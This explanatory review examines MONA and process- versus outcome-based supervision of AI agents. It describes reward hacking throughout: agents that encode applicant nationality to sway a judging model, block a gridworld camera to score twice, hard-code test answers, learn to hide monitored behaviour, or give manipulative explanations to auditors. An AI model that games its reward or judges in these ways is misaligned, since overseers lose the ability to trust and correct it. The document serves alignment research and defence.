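MONA's developers then stopped asking a language model to rate the loan summary. Instead, they gave the summary to a frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval. The agent in training still optimised only one step at a time, and its own later decision had no effect on the summary's reward.

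The hacking came back, and the agent's decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. Freezing the second model had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but the agent could still get more reward by writing summaries that influenced the frozen model.

This is the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to reward parts by their effect on the whole. It shows that a short horizon doesn't prevent these hacks if the reward for the current step includes the outcome. Having a different model complete the task doesn't help either, because that model can be influenced without any intention to cheat.

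Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer judges a step | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task from there | Only steps that the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
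| Finishes the task in a simulator | Steps that lead the overseer to complete a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Almost any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the final reward | The same hacks as in ordinary training |

The main experiments used the kind of approval in the second row, and the frozen-model experiment illustrates the fourth. The order is based mostly on argument, since the researchers didn't test all six in one environment.

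Better predictions can be less safe, as in a prediction market. If traders notice that a summary will lead to a high score, they can bet on it without saying that the score comes from the applicant's nationality, and the overseer approves because the price is high.

### Why the two remedies conflict

Optimas and C3 reward a step based on what happens when the later parts run, which puts them near the bottom of that table. This feedback corrects for local checks that ignore the rest of the task, but it also rewards steps that set up a later hack.

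Suppose that the Lisbon agent makes two early choices. It writes a summary of the traveller's emails, which may or may not include the time of the meeting, and it writes the checklist. The judge doesn't realise that the meeting time matters and gives both summaries the same score:

| Early choice | Judge's score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with the meeting time | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Summary without it | 0.7 | 0.25 |
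| Thorough checklist | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trivial checklist | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If training uses only the judge's scores, the agent learns to write the thorough checklist but has no incentive to include the meeting time, however many trips fail. If the final score is also fed back to both choices, the agent learns to include the meeting time, but it also learns to write the trivial checklist. The developer can't tell from the scores which of these lessons to keep, because in both cases the scores show only that one choice led to a higher number.

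Using outcomes becomes more tempting as tasks get longer. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, supervising each step has become a central problem as task length grows, but judges trained without a check on correctness tend to reward steps that merely look plausible.

Recent experiments show that using the final result can improve training. *AttnSR* (2026) estimates which earlier steps a model relied on for its final response, then rewards or penalises those steps depending on how the task ended. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this method achieved a 97.1% success rate, compared with 91.2% for a standard training algorithm.

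In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), models often worked on an easy subgoal before the one they needed to meet first. The same models could tell which actions had contributed to the goal when they saw the whole run and were asked about each action. Training on these judgements improved agents in ALFWorld and in a simulated online shop, even on tasks that the judging model rarely completed itself. MONA rules out this kind of hindsight, because a judge who sees that a run ended well may approve the steps that set up a hack.

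How serious the conflict is depends on how reliable the final score is. In Go, the rules define exactly who has won, so a strange move that leads to a win was a good move. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant. When the score is imperfect, a strange step before a high score might be brilliant or part of a hack. Simulated household tasks are closer to Go than research reports or business plans are, because a program can check whether an object is in the right place.

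In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They warned against using the monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training, because an agent can then learn to hide the behaviour the monitor flags instead of avoiding it. They compared this to weak antibiotics selecting for resistant bacteria.

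Developers who keep outcomes out of the reward can still measure them, for example by grading a random sample of finished trips to see how often the whole task fails. The agent gains nothing from a better grade if the grade doesn't affect its training. But developers then need another way to fix any failures they find, such as telling the judge that meeting times matter.

### A reproduction with learned approval

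Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the gridworld result and then tried approval from imperfect, trained overseers.

| Agent | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The numbers in the top two rows come from data that the MONA team released with its code. They confirm the original results but don't come from an independent repeat of the training.

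For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of what agents did in the grid. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of the hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

The agent didn't hack, but it also rarely completed the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training it might have learned the task or the hack, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

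Heath's overseer was also trained on examples labelled for hacking, which MONA is supposed to do without. These labels are easy to produce in a grid world, where a program can detect that the camera is blocked, but nobody can label hacks that nobody can recognise.

### Hacks that MONA leaves in place

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the coding environment, some agents wrote code that recognised each test's input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the general problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. Lindner told Filan that such hacks are easier to find and fix than hacks spread over many steps. This is plausible when steps are small, but a step that covers the whole hotel booking leaves a lot of room for cheating. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that people can judge each one accurately and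 no single step can do unacceptable harm.

Agents can also exploit a judge's mistakes within the work it judges, as did the model that learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you". *ScalePRM* (2025) and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describe other models that learned to mislead their judges. None of these experiments used MONA, but MONA would leave the same incentives in place. An agent might also justify a step to a human overseer with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that nobody can find.

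An overseer can also wrongly approve a step because they foresee its good result but not how the agent will get it. Filan raised the case of an agent that proposes a new company structure. The overseer correctly predicts large profits but doesn't realise that they will come from wrongdoing, and so approves. The overseer would have had no reason to approve without foreseeing the profits, and would have refused if they had understood the whole plan.

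Lindner agreed this could happen, especially with prediction markets. He thought it unlikely when people judge plans by thinking them through, because someone who can foresee the result will usually also see how it comes about. Filan was less sure. If an agent hands work to another program or company, for instance, an overseer may know the goal of that program or company without knowing how it will reach it. Nobody has measured how often overseers make this mistake.

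An agent can also stumble on a hack without any incentive to set it up. If the preparation happens to look like good work, the overseer will approve it, and the agent can then exploit the resulting situation. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than finding a hack through deliberate optimisation, but because it is possible, they cannot prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks.

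The theorem covers only incentives that come from the reward. A model may acquire goals in other ways, such as from the text it learned from before reinforcement learning or from its developers' attempts to give it a character. If one of these goals requires a long, hidden plan, MONA doesn't remove the goal, even though it doesn't reward the plan.

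## What ignoring outcomes costs in ability

Training on judged steps discourages long plans that the overseer doesn't understand, whether they are harmful or useful. An agent that learns only from the overseer's approval has no reason to take a step if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. The performance that developers give up for safety is called an *alignment tax*. Claims about the size of this tax for judged steps still rest largely on argument rather than measurement.

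### Good steps that nobody approves

The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts. AlphaGo had learned partly from the results of games against itself, so it could discover strong moves that no expert would have recommended. An overseer who scored each move in advance would probably have given this one a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

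In the Lisbon example, the agent might have three ways to get the traveller to the meeting:

| Plan | Overseer's estimate of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight that lands at 23:50 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Morning flight with a change in Madrid | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flight to Porto, then a train | 0.4 | 0.9 |

An agent trained on the overseer's approval learns to fly via Madrid, while one trained on results learns to go through Porto. The overseer misjudges two of the plans, but only the mistake about Porto matters, because it changes which plan the overseer ranks first. That mistake lowers the success rate by 0.2, and such losses multiply on tasks with many steps.

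### When judging is easier than doing

An agent trained on an overseer's approval can learn to do more than the overseer could alone. Farquhar and colleagues argue that evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with it and carrying it out, so an agent trained with MONA could still become better than any person.

Suppose one in ten of an agent's proposals is good, and the overseer correctly judges 90% of the good proposals and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the overseer approves 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones, so half of the approved proposals are good. An agent that learns to make proposals like the approved ones improves from 10% good proposals to 50%, even if the overseer's own ideas would be good only 10% of the time.

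| Share of proposals that are good | Good share of approved proposals, overseer 90% accurate | Good share of approved proposals, overseer 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

Approval always helps in this calculation, but it helps only a little when good proposals are rare. The calculation also assumes that the overseer's mistakes are random. If the overseer reliably mistakes a certain kind of bad proposal for a good one, training makes that kind more common.

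### Projects that an auditor can't follow

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced systems to lose a great deal of ability if training ignores outcomes. He analysed a version of process-based supervision proposed by Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI system thinks privately for any length of time and then writes down its next step. People audit a random selection of these steps before anyone carries them out, and training never uses what happens afterwards. In 2025, Byrnes added a note that the idea is now also called MONA.

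Byrnes agrees that this training wouldn't reward a system for gaining real-world power, but he thinks people underestimate how strange the resulting agent would be. He compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then judge them on that email alone. Even a lazy employee knows they will see their boss again next week.

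One of his examples is an agent that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier how hot its factory gets the steel during tempering. This could be an excellent question or a waste of time, and an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell which. The agent is optimizing only for the audit, so the auditor has to rate this question above thousands of others that sound just as reasonable. This case matches the bottom row of the table, where most of the proposals that even a 99% accurate overseer approves are bad.

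An agent's questions are especially hard to judge because their value depends on what the agent would do with each possible answer. The auditor could find this out by redoing much of the project, but then using the agent would save little work.

Byrnes conceded that the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time, which weren't very good at figuring things out on their own. His forecast depends on advanced AI learning somewhat like a human brain, and he worried that he had missed good counterarguments.

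Karnofsky seems to expect ignoring outcomes to cause a smaller loss of ability. The agent could make the auditor's job easier by explaining, for example, that the wing's strength depends on the bolts, whose strength depends on the tempering temperature. An engineer could check this without having followed the rest of the project. Byrnes expects such explanations to become more manipulative as training continues, particularly where auditors can't check them.

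### Early experiments with maths problems

In the first experiments on language models, ignoring outcomes reduced ability little or not at all. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among correct answers, how often the reasoning contained a mistake.

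The outcome-based method trained the model to imitate whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. The simplest process-based method trained it to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a verifier (a second model that scores solutions) chose among them.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
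|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Verifier trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Verifier trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then scores from an answer-trained verifier | The same verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a step-trained verifier | The same verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

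Both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but more of the correct answers had faulty reasoning when the model was trained on final answers alone. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer. The reasoning figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters noticed lowers the 19.8% and 11.4% in the first two rows to 7.9% and 4.8%.

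The method in the last row is the closest to MONA. The model wrote 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one with the highest score, and then trained on the resulting solutions. When each model gave one answer per problem, this method had an error rate of 34.4%, compared with 31.2% for the method in the row above and 35.0% for training on human solutions and then on final answers.

The researchers still used outcomes to develop the step-trained verifier. They started it from the weights of a verifier trained on final answers, let the people who labelled steps see a reference solution, and used final-answer errors to choose among five versions of the model.

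Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared verifiers on harder problems. One learned from about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, and another learned only whether the final answers were right. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each verifier picked the one it rated highest. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the results were:

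| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Step-trained verifier | 72.9% |
| Answer-trained verifier | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 61.3% |

The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical sets, and those trained with step labels again performed better. They concluded that judging steps had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also worked better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the result, limits this claim to mathematics.

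The experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from step rewards, because the researchers never used the verifiers' scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The people who labelled the steps also knew the correct final answers.

Neither experiment resembles a long agent task. A line of algebra can be judged on its own, but the value of a web search or an email depends on what happens next. In mathematics, wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so training on answers indirectly teaches good steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a verifier on answer labels and found that it agreed with those labels 77% of the time, but with human step labels 85% of the time. They warn that in other areas a bad step can improve the result, as when an agent manipulates users into giving it better ratings.

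They recommend training on outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and on steps otherwise. For example, a program can improve the layout of a computer chip by measuring its size and power consumption, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

### Models that learn from final answers

Outcomes can be measured in mathematics and programming, and training on those measures has been very successful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the final answer was chosen by a vote among several of its answers. It learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.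 The researchers had suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The researchers added a reward for sticking to one language to make the reasoning easier to follow, and performance fell slightly.

DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team did not use learned judges of either steps or results on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that step judges usually fail on problems harder than those in the two standard collections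 used by Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues.

These results are evidence against scoring each line of a model's reasoning, but we can infer little about MONA from them. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. R1-Zero wrote its whole solution before receiving either, so the solution was a single step and MONA would have allowed the same reward. MONA differs from R1-Zero's training method only when an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again.

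### How much ability agents lose

Researchers could measure how much ability an agent loses when training ignores outcomes by training one copy on judgments of its steps and another on its final results, then comparing the two on long tasks. Nobody seems to have done this with language models on realistic tasks.

Heath's grid world comes closest to showing that ignoring outcomes reduces ability, since agents completed the task far less often with learned approval than with ideal approval. But training was short, and Heath notes that the simple classifiers he used as overseers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Either problem could explain the gap, rather than the lack of outcomes in the reward.

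Comparing rewards can also make the loss of ability look larger than it is. In MONA's loan experiment, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the "correct" decision 70% of the time, and nationality did so every time. An agent that honestly used cash flow could therefore score up to 30 percentage points below one that cheated by using nationality, even if it was no worse at the intended task. To measure lost ability, researchers need a score that agents can't game, and developers who have such a score have less need for MONA.

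Many successful step judges learn from outcomes themselves. An agent's success with such a judge shows that detailed feedback helps, but not that the agent could have succeeded without outcomes. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that step labels mostly come from human annotators or from having a model finish the solution several times from a given step and checking the results. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that a step's correctness has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

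### Results as a check on the system

Developers who measure whole-task results but don't use them as rewards can decide not to release an agent whose trips to Lisbon fail too often, or they can change the judge's criteria and retrain the agent.

This middle course keeps MONA's incentives within each training run, and it can sometimes recover lost ability. Once Go players understood move 37, a teacher could approve similar moves. But someone has to try such a move first, and an agent trained only on approval rarely will. Developers could let a separate program learn from outcomes in a simulator, then study what it finds.

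Lightman and colleagues used final answers in a similar way to improve their verifier. They looked for solutions that the verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since it had to be mistaken about at least one step. People then identified the wrong step. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions to label mainly in this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful for training.

### How outcomes get back in

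Even a simple release test favours agents that do well on it for the wrong reasons. Suppose that 5% of training runs happen to produce an agent that writes trivial checklists, and that these agents always pass the final test. The developer keeps training new agents until one passes. If honest agents pass with probability $h$, the chance that the released agent writes trivial checklists is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,h}$$

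| Honest agents that pass | Chance that the released agent writes trivial checklists |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |

Making the test harder therefore increases the risk if the hack still passes it. Picking the highest-scoring of many agents also increases the risk. If the hack always earns the top score, a developer who trains 20 agents and releases the highest-scoring one has a 64% chance of releasing one that hacks.

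Choosing among 20 agents exerts much weaker pressure than training on outcomes. The choice provides at most about 4.3 bits of information, while R1-Zero's training used roughly 5.3 million graded answers.

Revising the judge can let much more information about outcomes into training. Suppose a developer tries changes to the judge's instructions and keeps every change that raises the final score. One change, an instruction to prefer short checklists, raises the average score from 0.6 to 1.0. The agent still learns only from the judge, but the judge now rewards the hack. Automatically testing thousands of such changes would be a slow form of reinforcement learning on outcomes.

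To prevent this, developers can require a reason for each change other than its effect on the score. For example, if a traveller gets stuck at the airport because the last bus has left, that is a good reason to tell the judge to check late-night transport. "Short checklists score better" is not a good reason. This rule still depends on people noticing what went wrong. A stranded traveller will complain, but a trivial checklist that gets full marks may go unnoticed because nobody complains about it.

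It also helps to hold back a test that developers haven't used in the revisions, such as a set of new trips and a grader who phones the hotels. The test becomes less independent each time they use its results to choose the next change, so they eventually need a new one.
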